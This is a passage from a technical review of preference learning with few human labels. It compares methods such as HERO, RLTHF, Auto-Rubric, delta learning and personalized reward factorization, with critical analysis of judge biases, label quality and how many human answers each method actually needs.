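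HERO came first on all four prompts, but by very different margins. The mountain prompt asked for "beautiful mountains viewed from a train window", and the original model often left out the window. A longer prompt from GPT-4, which described the window frame, raised the success rate to 94% without any human judgements. For the cat and narcissus prompts, GPT-4's longer versions gave worse results than the originals.

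DreamBooth fine-tunes a generator to imitate a few example images, here the four that the evaluator liked best in the first batch. On narcissus, its success rate ranged from 43% to 96% depending on the wording used for training and generation. One version that kept the full task prompt reached 91%, the same as HERO. So on two of the four tasks, picking four pictures gave most or all of the benefit. DreamBooth hardly helped with the rose or the cat, perhaps because examples show what to draw but not which mistakes to avoid.

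The general reward model, PickScore, learned from 584,000 preference pairs. Training against it for 50 rounds, instead of HERO's eight, improved the results for the rose but made those for the mountain slightly worse. Hiranaka and colleagues suspect that most people prefer landscapes without a window in view. If so, PickScore's many labels on general taste were less useful than 512 labels on the actual request.

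HERO's success rates on the rose and the cat also varied across the three evaluators, with standard deviations of 12 and 13 percentage points. Each evaluator judged the model they had trained themselves, so they may have judged it generously.

### Why eight best choices matter

Hiranaka and colleagues removed parts of HERO one at a time on the narcissus task, with 512 marks each time and 200 test images.

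| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40% |
| 1 for good images, 0 for bad ones | 78% |
| Similarity to the good images, without a trained embedding | 76% |
| Similarity to the good images, with the embedding | 82% |
| Similarity to the best image, with the embedding (HERO) | 91% |

Simple good-or-bad rewards produce most of the gain. The embedding adds 6 points when the reward is similarity to the average good image, and using similarity to the single best image instead adds another 9. With 200 test images, the standard error of either difference is 3 to 4 points, before counting variation between training runs, so the 6-point gain could be chance.

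The 9 points are surprising if we only count information. When 40% of a batch of 64 images is good, marking them all gives up to 62 bits, and picking the best of the 26 good ones adds at most 4.7 bits. But the pick gives training a much better target than the average good image, which may not resemble any picture the evaluator would want. The best of 64 samples ranks on average above 98% of what the generator produces, as the earlier quantile calculation showed.

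The choice of reused noise also affects the results. On the cat task, starting every image near the single best one gave 71% success and made early training unstable, because the model could converge on one flawed image. Starting evenly from all the good images gave about the same result. The half-and-half mixture did best, and training with ordinary random noise improved the model more slowly than any of these methods.

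### What HERO leaves open

HERO produces both model weights and saved noise, and the researchers use both to generate test images. The baselines start from ordinary noise. HERO's success rates therefore reflect both a better model and a better starting point, and someone who shares only the weights should expect lower rates.

It also trains on one prompt at a time, though some of what it learns carries over to other prompts. A model trained by an evaluator who liked snowy mountains also drew snow for a prompt about a hiker, and training on one suggestive prompt raised the share of safe images on 14 related prompts from 57.5% to 87%. But these prompts closely resemble the training prompts, and the tests again used the saved noise. D3PO has a similar restriction. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, a 2025 survey, points out that a reward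 model can be reused for new prompts and later rounds of training, whereas methods that train directly on preferences need fresh data.

With HERO, the model learns from the best image in a batch, so the first batch has to contain a good one. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a batch of 64 images has only a 47% chance of including a success. HERO makes rare successes common, but it doesn't help with tasks at which the model never succeeds.

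Rewarding images for resembling one picture also makes the output less varied. HERO's images varied slightly less than the original model's and, on the cat and mountain tasks, less than DreamBooth's. This hardly matters for a single illustration but might for a product that shows users several options.

Finally, Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and the tasks reflect its weaknesses. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) notes that preference data from an old model may no longer work for a new one. A small labelling budget is an advantage here, because five minutes of marking is easy to repeat, whereas repeating 851,000 comparisons is impractical.

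### Improving one image by ranking

If the goal is a single good picture, there may be no need to change the model at all. Tang and colleagues applied the ranking algorithm described earlier, called ZO-RankSGD, to the initial noise alone. The user ranks images generated from slightly altered copies of the noise, $z_T + \mu\xi_i$, where each $\xi_i$ is a random direction and μ sets the size of the change. The update is

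$$z_T \leftarrow z_T + \frac{\eta}{E} \sum_{i \succ j} (\xi_i - \xi_j)$$

where the sum runs over the E pairs that the ranking implies and η is the step size. The sum reduces to a simple set of weights. With six images in full order, the directions get weights of 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5, divided by 15. If the user ranks only the best two, the weights are 5 and 3 for those and −2 for each of the others, divided by 9.

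The method relies on a deterministic sampler, so that small changes in the noise usually produce similar images. A smaller μ gives a more accurate direction, but below some point people can't tell the images apart. Tang and colleagues set μ to 0.1.

In the image experiment, the screen showed six pictures per round. The user ranked the pictures in one round and chose the best one in the next, which included the current image, the winner of the ranking and several images at progressively shorter steps in the new direction. If the current image won, the algorithm kept it, asked for another ranking and averaged the new direction with the old one. This continued for 10 to 20 rounds.

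The published examples show better fingers and eyes, more convincing muscles, and a glass of orange juice that was missing before. When CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, did the ranking instead of people for 50 rounds, some images ended up worse than they started. The researchers did all the human ranking themselves and present selected examples without success rates.

In ten to twenty rounds of six images, the user looks at 60 to 120 pictures. Picking the best of that many fresh random samples would also be hard to beat, since that sample would on average rank above 98 or 99% of the generator's output. The paper compares its results with the starting images and with CLIP's, but not with this simpler method. Ranking probably works better when the user already likes a picture and wants to fix a detail, since fresh samples would not preserve the rest of the picture.

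*Fast Direct* (2025) also steers a generator towards images that a black-box rater scores highly, without retraining it. Its experiments allowed 50 batches of queries, which comes to 1,600 ratings at 32 images per batch, the size used for the DDPO baseline. This is close to HERO's scale, but the ratings came from Gemini rather than people.

### Exploration with an image generator

HERO looks for new images only near those the evaluator liked. SEIKO, from 2024, explores deliberately. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, collected numerical scores in rounds, fitted a reward model $\hat r$ after each round, and added a bonus $\hat g$ for images about which the reward model was unsure. The updated generator then aims for the distribution

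$$p_{\text{new}} \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{\hat r + \hat g}{\alpha + \beta}\right)\, p_{\text{current}}^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\; p_{\text{start}}^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The constants α and β set the penalties for moving away from the starting model and the current one. Any image the starting model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, so people aren't asked to judge images that are just static.

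SEIKO fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for aesthetic quality with 15,360 scores, collected in four rounds that doubled in size from 1,024 to 8,192. It reached an average score of 8.2 on a scale of 1 to 10. Using all the scores on images from the starting model gave 7.2, and collecting them in rounds without the bonus or the pull towards the current model gave 6.2, so collecting labels during training did not help by itself. All the scores came from an aesthetic predictor, not from people. A person would need more than two hours to give that many, even at half a second each.

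### Stretching human pairs with models

The newer methods aim at improvement on any prompt, and they do it by combining some human pairs with many labels from models.

SAIL (He et al.) starts with 50,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, about 6% of the collection. After training on these with Diffusion-DPO, the model generates eight images for each new prompt and ranks them by its own score, the $s_\theta$ given above, averaged over ten random draws of noise. The best and worst images form a new pair. Each round mixes these new pairs with human ones, which keeps the model from reinforcing its own mistakes.

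After three rounds, SAIL slightly beat full Diffusion-DPO on three of four automatic measures. On the fourth, PickScore, it rose from 20.62 to 21.00, slightly below Diffusion-DPO's 21.07. The 50,000 human pairs alone had raised PickScore to 20.80, so more than half of the gain came from the model's own labels. This is better than one might expect, since the text policy covered earlier could pick the preferred answer from its own scores at most 63% of the time. But no people compared the images in these tests, and small differences between automatic scores may not be visible.

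PrefLens, described in *Seeing Through Preferences* (Bansal, Srivastava and Karande, November 2026), starts with 7,459 pairs of images judged by people. It keeps only the preferred image of each pair and makes 100 damaged copies of it, each with 3 to 11 random alterations such as blurring, warping, added noise or a missing region. Two reward models score the copies, and the algorithm drops those whose scores are too close to the original's. It then groups the rest and selects a varied subset from each group. Every selected copy becomes the losing image in a new pair.

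Three annotators ranked images from the original model, a model trained on the human pairs and a model trained with PrefLens, using 100 prompts from each of three test sets. With SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, they ranked the PrefLens model's images first 60 to 69% of the time and those from the model trained on the human pairs first 19 to 21%. By automatic scores, using every damaged copy also helped, but in most settings it helped less than using only the selected ones.

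Training on the plain human pairs with Diffusion-DPO barely changed either generator, so they were a weak baseline. With a different loss, DSPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on the same pairs reached an average win rate of 66% against the original model, and PrefLens added only 6 points. It is also unclear how much the human choices contributed, because the main comparisons include no version that damages the rejected images, or random ones, instead of the preferred ones. Almost any clean picture is better than a blurred copy of itself, so the model probably learns more about avoiding visible defects from the new pairs than about taste.

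Neither figure includes all the human labels. One of PrefLens's two reward models, ImageReward, was trained on about 137,000 human comparisons, and the other predicts people's aesthetic ratings. A team working in a style that those models can't score reliably can't count on the same reduction in labels.

| Method | Human answers | Labels from models | What improves | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
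| SAIL | 50,000 pairs | The generator's own | Any prompt | Automatic scores |
| PrefLens | 7,459 pairs | Two reward models | Any prompt | Three annotators, automatic scores |
| D3PO, hands | 5,000 marks | None | One prompt | People |
| HERO | 512 to 1,152 marks, 8 or 9 best choices | None | One prompt and close relatives | The evaluators who trained it |
| ZO-RankSGD | 10 to 20 rankings and best choices | None | One image | The researchers |

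The number of human answers falls from 50,000 to 20 down the table, but the range of images that improve also narrows. HERO solves a smaller problem than SAIL, so it is not a hundred times as efficient.

Other recent methods don't require people to compare images. The *Free Lunch* paper has a language model write a matching and a mismatched caption for each picture. That can teach a generator to follow prompts, but a mismatched caption doesn't show which of two faithful pictures looks better. The 2025 survey describes a method by Li and colleagues that learns from likes and dislikes of single images, which many products already record. In their tests it beat both Diffusion-DPO and imitation of good examples.

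When models supply the labels, people's time is no longer the main expense. *SPROUT* (2026) reports that generating and scoring images takes more than half of each training iteration, and that this work grows in proportion to the number of prompts. PrefLens avoids part of it by damaging existing pictures, which takes much less computation than generating new ones.

None of these experiments involved video, and HERO's timings would not apply to it. Watching 512 five-second clips takes 43 minutes, about ten times as long as marking 512 pictures. A video team would gain more from showing several clips side by side, or from judging still frames when a single frame shows the defect.

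### Spending the first thousand judgements

For a single prompt or a narrow style, the methods that take the least effort should come first. Marking 64 images takes half a minute and shows how often the generator already succeeds, to within about 6 percentage points. Rewriting the prompt would have nearly solved the mountain task, and testing the new prompt takes another 64 marks. The next step is fine-tuning on four good images from the first batch, which worked well for two of HERO's four tasks.

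HERO's procedure is a reasonable use of the next 500 judgements if the model still fails often but sometimes succeeds. If it almost never succeeds, the money is better spent on a stronger base model. Someone other than the evaluator should judge the final batch without knowing which model made each image, and should also see images generated from ordinary noise.

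## Letting a model supply the other labels

A judge model can label thousands of pairs overnight at very little cost, so a team that can afford 1,000 human labels may want a model to supply another 50,000. But the policy may then learn the judge's preferences instead of the annotators'. The methods below differ in how they use human labels to prevent this, and some use no new human labels.

### Correcting the labels that look wrong

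RLTHF, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, reserves human labelling for pairs that a model judge probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested it on two public collections, HH-RLHF (161,000 pairs of chatbot answers) and TL;DR (93,000 pairs of summaries). GPT-4o first labelled every pair, with 74.7% accuracy on HH-RLHF and 78.8% on TL;DR.

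To find the errors, the researchers trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and then had it score the same pairs. For each pair they computed

$$\Delta = r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)$$

where $y_w$ is the output that GPT-4o preferred. A reward model mostly learns patterns that hold across many pairs. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers specific apologies but once picks the vague apology C over A. The reward model will probably still score A higher, so Δ is negative for that pair. Sorting all the pairs by Δ gives a falling curve, which the method divides at two bends where the slope changes sharply.

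| Part of the curve | Reward difference Δ | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first bend | Large and positive | The judge's label stays |
| Between the bends | Small | Early rounds leave out many of these pairs |
| After the second bend | Around zero or negative | People label a batch |
| Far end | As negative as the first bend is positive | The method reverses the label without asking anyone |

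The next reward model trains on the trusted judge labels and the human labels, with each human label repeated four times, and then the scoring starts again. Each round uses human labels for 4% of a random quarter of the collection, or 1% of the whole. The headline figure of 6 to 7% amounts to about 9,700 human labels for HH-RLHF and 6,500 for TL;DR, which is well beyond a small team's budget.

The last reward model then relabels the whole collection. A new reward model trained on those labels reached 91.8% accuracy on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR. The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with DPO on each set of labels.

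| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All reference labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| People's original answers | 51.0% | 59.4% |

*Win rates against the supervised fine-tuned model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.*

The last two rows differ because some of the "human" reference labels were not people's original answers. Before the experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original answers and reversed those it disagreed with, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They then used the altered labels both as the truth and in place of annotators' answers. A judge that matched these labels perfectly on HH-RLHF would agree with only 75% of people's original answers.

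The researchers altered the labels because both collections contain many mistakes, which would end up among the pairs that RLTHF sends to people. The altered labels trained better policies, at least in Claude's judgement. But they also suit a method that looks for disagreement with a reward model, since they contain few answers that a reward model can't fit. Real annotators would probably make more mistakes on the hard pairs than on average ones, and the experiment doesn't account for those extra mistakes.

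It does show that a few corrections can have little effect when mixed with many judge labels. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds when human labels were repeated and doubtful judge labels were left out. Without those two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8% with the same number of human labels, compared with 75.7% with none.

### A policy that labels its own outputs

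Spread Preference Annotation, which Kim, Lee and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, has no separate judge. It first trains a policy with DPO on a small seed of labelled pairs. The policy then samples two outputs for each new prompt and labels them with its own score:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_1) - s_\theta(x, y_2)\big)$$

As before, $s_\theta$ is β times the log of the ratio of the output's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. If $s_\theta$ is 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B, the policy labels A as better with 73% confidence. It trains on these labels, giving less weight to the least confident ones, and repeats the process with new prompts.

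The seed was about 2,000 pairs, or 3.3% of the UltraFeedback collection. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy's win rate rose from about 5% to 21%, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from about 8% to 15%. The policy beat one trained on all the labels. However, GPT-4 had supplied UltraFeedback's labels, so this experiment doesn't show what 2,000 human labels would achieve.

A policy can learn from its own labels, possibly because the seed labels teach it something general, such as a preference for specific answers, which self-labelling then applies to new prompts. The labels can be quite inaccurate and still help. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a policy's own scores picked the right winner at most 63% of the time. By the earlier noise formula, a label with that accuracy is worth 0.07 of a clean one, so 58,000 of them would be worth about 3,900. The formula assumes independent errors,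 but a policy that scores apologies wrongly will mislabel every pair that involves them.

In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) compared several ways to add pairs to a seed set of 1,000 human-labelled pairs. They trained a reward model on each enlarged set, used it to pick the best of 16 outputs, and scored the picks with Skywork, an established reward model.

| Source of the added pairs | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
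|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 0.69 |
| The model compares its own outputs | 1.77 | 0.95 |
| The model's own reward picks the winner | 1.63 | 0.75 |
| The likelier output wins | 1.32 | 0.62 |
| An established reward model labels them | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| Variations in embedding space | 2.20 | 1.48 |

*Average Skywork score after enlarging the seed eightfold. The last method started from slightly different scores, 1.43 and 0.78.*

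Self-labelling helped, but less than labels from a better-informed model. Labelling by raw likelihood made results worse, so it matters that Spread Preference Annotation instead uses the change in likelihood since the starting model.

LENS, the method in the last row, makes new pairs from the language model's embeddings of the preferred and rejected outputs, without generating text. It compresses each embedding, adds a little random noise and expands it again to produce variants, then pairs every variant of a preferred output with the variants of the rejected one. This took 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 for writing and labelling new outputs. The new pairs add no preference judgments, so they probably help by training the reward model to give similar outputs similar scores. The main scores come from Skywork, another model, so they measure agreement with that model and not with people.

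### Seventy pairs turned into written criteria

A model can also use human labels to write the judge's instructions. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Auto-Rubric, in which a language model reads a prompt, two outputs and the label, and writes criteria that explain the label. It then judges the pair using those criteria. If it picks the wrong output, it revises the criteria, up to ten times.

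Many pairs lead to nearly the same criteria, so a second step keeps only a varied set. It represents each criterion as an embedding and looks for the set that maximises

$$\frac12 \log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n} E^{\top} E\right)$$

where the columns of E are the embeddings of the n chosen criteria and ε is 0.5. This resembles the determinant used earlier to choose varied questions. If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion scores 0.80. Adding an unrelated one raises the score to 1.10, while adding a duplicate leaves it at 0.80.

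The algorithm takes ten pairs at a time and stops once two batches in a row add almost nothing. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human labels, it stopped after 70 pairs, about 1.5% of the source data. The model then grouped the roughly 60 remaining criteria under five headings, including factual accuracy and clear structure.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no criteria | 74.4% | 81.8% |
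| With five labelled examples in the prompt | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| With a hand-written prompt from Arena-Hard | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| With criteria from human labels | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| With criteria from GPT-4's labels | 80.5% | 84.4% |
| Skywork reward model of the same size | 78.2% | 82.0% |

*Accuracy of judges in the experiments by Xie and colleagues.*

The Skywork model was trained on 26 million pairs, so the researchers describe their result as a 370,000-fold reduction in data. But Qwen3-8B averaged almost the same as Skywork without any criteria. The 70 pairs added 2.8 points to the judge's score, and with the hand-written prompt alone the judge scored higher than Skywork on RewardBench 2. With the same criteria, Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker judge, rose only from 43.8% to 45.4% on that benchmark. A Skywork model trained on more data averaged 90.9%, higher than every judge with criteria.

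It also made little difference whether people or GPT-4 supplied the labels. This suggests that the criteria mostly describe generally good answers, which the judge could already recognize, rather than the particular taste of HelpSteer3's annotators. The criteria still produced useful training labels. When the judge labelled pairs for DPO, the policy's style-adjusted win rate on Arena-Hard was 57.0%, compared with 50.3% for a policy trained on Skywork's labels.

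Written criteria don't always help. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, had two 8-billion-parameter models write criteria for each prompt and then judge pairs with them. Most criteria hardly changed the judges' confidence. On prompts where GPT-5 rated some criteria good and others bad, the good ones raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 61% to 75%, and the bad ones lowered it to 49%. Auto-Rubric's check against a known label removes some bad criteria. In its ablation, a judge using unchecked first drafts of the criteria scored 79.8% on RewardBench 2, compared with 82.3% for the full method.

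More labels may not improve the criteria much. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, used 3,000 pairs to train a model that writes separate criteria for each prompt. With these criteria, an unmodified Qwen3-8B judge reached 86.1% on RM-Bench, while Xie and colleagues report 88.3% for the same judge with criteria from 70 pairs. However, the two set-ups differ, and comparisons between papers are unreliable because even without criteria, Qwen3-8B scored 80.1% on RM-Bench in Kawabata and Sugawara's tests and 86.9% in Xie and colleagues' tests.

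### The same method for images

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the idea to image generators. A vision-language model, which can read text and pictures, writes five sets of criteria for each labelled pair and checks them against the label. It then combines those that pass into one list, with headings such as lighting, anatomy and legible text. As few as 100 pairs were enough. These pairs come from a collection of images made with GPT-4o, and the number of human answers behind them may differ from 100.

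During training, the generator makes two images per prompt and the judge picks one using the list. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −0.1. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the FLUX.1-dev generator's score rose from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects.

With the same judge and no criteria, it rose to 0.77. The criteria helped, but across the text-to-image benchmarks the judge alone accounted for 61 to 80% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from knowledge Gemini had before it was given any of the pairs.

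### Labels from model strength alone

In 2025, Geng and colleagues proposed the delta learning hypothesis and used it to build preference pairs without an annotator or a judge. A stronger and a weaker model each answer a prompt, and the stronger model's answer counts as preferred. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on answers from Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. It matched Tülu 3, an open model that started from the same point but used much stronger models, such as GPT-4o, for its preference data.

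Both of the models that wrote the answers were weaker than the one that learned from them. This can work because DPO learns from the difference between the two answers and doesn't simply copy the better one. Pukdee and colleagues' result, described earlier, makes this precise. If winners and losers come from separate sources, the utility that fits the labels is the log of the ratio between the two sources' probabilities. Putting that utility into the formula behind DPO gives

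$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{strong}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{weak}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the strong model offers to finish earlier in 30% of its apologies, the weak model in 10% and the policy in 40%. With β = 1, the formula raises the policy's share to 72%, well above either model's. A smaller β would exaggerate the difference much more, but training normally stops long before the policy reaches this optimum.

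The ratio can also label existing pairs directly, by preferring the output with the higher ratio. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dr. SoW* with 221 combinations of models. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the gap in strength between the two models. When the models were about equally good, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

One pair of Mistral models reached 77.2%, or 82.6% with extra instructions for each type of prompt. The stronger model scored only 50.0% when asked to judge the outputs itself. Labels from the pair raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3-8B from 22.9% to 40.7%, while labels from ArmoRM, a trained reward model, raised it to 55.2%. On Arena-Hard, the Mistral pair's labels did better than ArmoRM's, with 37.4% against 30.6%. No one labelled new pairs of outputs for this, but the method reuses an earlier team's preference data,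 because the stronger Mistral model had already been trained on it with DPO.

Labels based on model strength work less well for training reward models. In ActiveUltraFeedback, they produced the best policy but a much weaker reward model than the gap-seeking methods did. This is probably because the reward model learns to identify which model wrote an answer, which helps little when it later has to compare two answers from the same policy.

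### Who supplied the "human" labels

| Method | Labels counted | Who supplied them | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLTHF | 6,500 to 9,700 | People, but a reward model had reversed 20 to 25% | Altered labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Spread Preference Annotation | 2,000 | GPT-4 | Model judges |
| LENS | 1,000 | People | Skywork, GPT-4 |
| Auto-Rubric | 70 | People or GPT-4 | Benchmark labels, model judges |
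| Delta learning | 0 | – | Standard benchmarks |
| Density ratio (Dr. SoW) | 0 new | – | Benchmark labels, model judges |

None of these studies had people compare the finished policies' outputs. If the judge that supplies the labels and the judge that evaluates the policy both give high scores to long, well-organised answers, the policy will score well whether or not users prefer such answers. Using a judge from a different company, as RLTHF did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies can have the same biases.

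The label counts also leave out what the models had learned from earlier preference data. A team that wants helpful general answers can benefit from that learning, but 70 pairs may not be enough if the team wants something unusual, such as a law firm's house style.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

Some judge errors behave like ordinary noise. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 91.7% of image pairs in their original order but only 61.5% with the two images swapped, so its choice depended on the order for at least 30% of the pairs. Written criteria narrowed the gap from 30.2 points to 27.8. Adding a fixed set of human-labelled examples with reasons narrowed it to 8.9, and average accuracy rose from 78.3% to 90.8%. Showing the images in random order turns this bias into noise that more labels can average out. Asking once in each order and dropping pairs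 with conflicting answers removes most of the bias.

A judge's bias toward longer outputs is harder to remove, because swapping the order doesn't change which output is longer. Suppose annotators prefer short apologies by 0.4 units of utility, so they choose them 60% of the time. If the judge's bias adds one unit to the long ones, it chooses the short ones only 35% of the time. With 100 judge labels, the estimate is 35% give or take 5 points. With 10,000, it is 35% give or take half a point, so the additional labels reduce the random error but leave the estimate about 25 points too low.

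RLTHF can't find such errors by looking for low values of Δ. If the judge consistently picks long apologies, the reward model learns to give them higher scores. A pair in which the judge picked a long, vague apology over a short, sincere one then gets a large positive Δ, and RLTHF treats its label as one of the most reliable. RLTHF partly guards against this by having people check a few of the most confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data, before the first correction round.

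Self-labelling has the same weakness, since the policy repeats its own mistakes. Written criteria have it too, because the judge itself checks them. First-draft criteria in Auto-Rubric recovered 93.9% of GPT-4's labels but only 86.1% of human ones. Revision raised these figures to 99.2% and 95.8%. People's preferences were harder for the model to explain, at least partly because people are less consistent. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* and *CDRRM* discard criteria that still lead the judge to contradict the label. Some of those labels are mistakes, but others may reflect real differences between the annotators' preferences and the judge's.

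Written criteria have an advantage if the difference is easy to put into words, because the team can read the list and add "prefer short answers" by hand. With delta learning, the team can only choose different models. If annotators prefer the weaker model's plain style, every label is reversed.

### Checking the judge with a random sample

The simplest safeguard is to set aside some pairs at random, before any method selects or filters them, and have people label them without seeing the judge's answers. Suppose the sample has 200 pairs, and people prefer the longer output in half of them. The judge agrees with people on 160 pairs, or 80%. That looks reassuring, since the trained annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another 73% of the time.

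The 40 disagreements are more informative than the 80% agreement rate. If the judge preferred the longer output in 30 of them and the shorter in 10, its errors are probably not random, because a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The same check works for any visible feature, such as flattery, bullet points or bright colours.

The sample also shows how much the judge's labels are worth. In this example, the judge picks the longer output 60% of the time and people pick it 50% of the time, a bias of 10 percentage points. The average squared error of n human answers is 0.25/n, while the judge's error never falls below the square of its bias. On the question of how often people prefer longer outputs, unlimited judge labels are therefore worth only

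$$\frac{0.25}{0.10^2} = 25$$

human answers. With a bias of 2 points, they would be worth 625.

A team that finds such a bias can change the judge's instructions and test the new instructions on a fresh random sample, or have people label the pairs in which the judge picked the longer output. It shouldn't replace the random sample with the pairs that a method marks as doubtful, because people would then never see the judge's most confident mistakes.

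## Learning one person's preferences from a handful of comparisons

The methods described so far fit one set of utilities for everyone, which hides lasting differences in taste, as in the earlier example of short and detailed apologies. Training a separate reward model for each user would take far more answers than most people will give. Even HERO, which learned one evaluator's taste, needed 512 marks for a single prompt.

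Personalized reward models need fewer answers from each person because they first learn from many people how tastes vary. They learn this from the disagreement between annotators that counted as noise earlier.

### A weighted sum of shared features

Three groups proposed much the same model in spring 2025. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, called it PReF, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, called it low-rank reward modelling, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, called it a reward-feature model. In all three, the reward for person u is

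$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

The features $\phi_j$ are the same for everyone. One might measure how warm an output is and another how brief. The weights $w_{u,j}$ are specific to person $u$. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference in reward between two outputs into the probability that the person prefers one to the other.

"Low-rank" describes a table of utilities with a row for each person and a column for each output. If J features are enough, every row is a mixture of the same J rows. A network computes the features from the text, so the model also covers outputs nobody has judged.

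Learning features and weights together is awkward because only their product affects the predictions, so doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves them unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues stabilise the training by starting from a matrix factorisation of the recorded answers and penalising large weights. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the person's J weights remain to be learned. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no local optima other than the global one.

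### Three answers and two features

Suppose the features are warmth and brevity, and a new user's weights are 1 and 2 in either order, each positive or negative. That makes eight possible people, all equally likely at first. We ask three questions:

1. Two apologies are equally long, but one is a unit warmer. The user picks the warmer one.
2. Two apologies are equally warm, but one is a unit shorter. The user picks the shorter one.
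3. One apology is a unit warmer and the other a unit shorter. The user picks the shorter one.

After each answer, we multiply the probability of each possible person by the Bradley–Terry probability of that answer and rescale.

| Weights for warmth and brevity | Before | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 12.5% | 18% | 32% | 47% |
| −1 and 2 | 12.5% | 7% | 12% | 23% |
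| 2 and 1 | 12.5% | 22% | 32% | 17% |
| −2 and 1 | 12.5% | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| Any with negative brevity | 50% | 50% | 19% | 5% |

After three answers, we still don't know the exact weights, but we are 95% sure that this user likes short apologies, including for prompts they have never seen. The first two answers made the third question worth asking. If the user had preferred the longer apology in question 2, we could have guessed the third answer.

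*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a similar procedure that uses real earlier users instead of the eight imaginary ones. Each answer shifts weight towards the earlier users who fit it, and the next question is the one expected to leave the least uncertainty. PReF can also write its own questions, by finding the combination of features whose weighting is least certain and generating two outputs that differ in that combination. In simulation, 15 such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Active selection seems more dependable here than it was for DPO, probably because there are so few unknowns.

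### When a few answers are too few

Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs. They learned features from 60 simulated raters, then predicted the choices of 500 new users.

| Answers from each new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

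A single reward model for everyone scored 62.6%, so personalizing with five answers or fewer made the predictions worse. Shenfeld and colleagues beat the shared model with five answers, but their simulated users had only two traits each.

Later methods are meant to make better use of the first few answers. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) learn a good starting point for the weights. They split each training user's answers in two, adjust the weights on one part, and move the starting point to reduce the error on the other. They put extra emphasis on users for whom the model's error is large, because the average error can be low even when the model does poorly for people with unusual preferences.

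*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduces VRF, a method that keeps a range of plausible tastes for each person. VRF also moves a prediction towards 50% when the features that matter to the person point to different options in a pair.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also trains on outputs that nobody has labelled. The model marks single outputs as good or bad for a particular person when it is confident, then retrains on those marks. This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which pairwise training doesn't provide. If one pair scores 101 and 100 and another scores 1 and 0, both pairs can be ranked correctly, but the loser of the first far outscores the winner of the second. *PerSPL* therefore pulls the average score of each pair towards zero.

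*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts the person's answers in the language model's prompt and trains the model to infer their taste, instead of using explicit weights. The training matters, because when Barreto and colleagues showed ten answers to the 2024 models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro without training them for the task, neither predicted the simulated users' choices better than chance.

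### Do 21 categories cover human preferences?

A small set of weights can describe a person's preferences only if people's preferences differ in a small number of ways. The most quoted evidence that they do comes from *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025), which reports that 21 categories capture over 89% of "preference variation across individuals".

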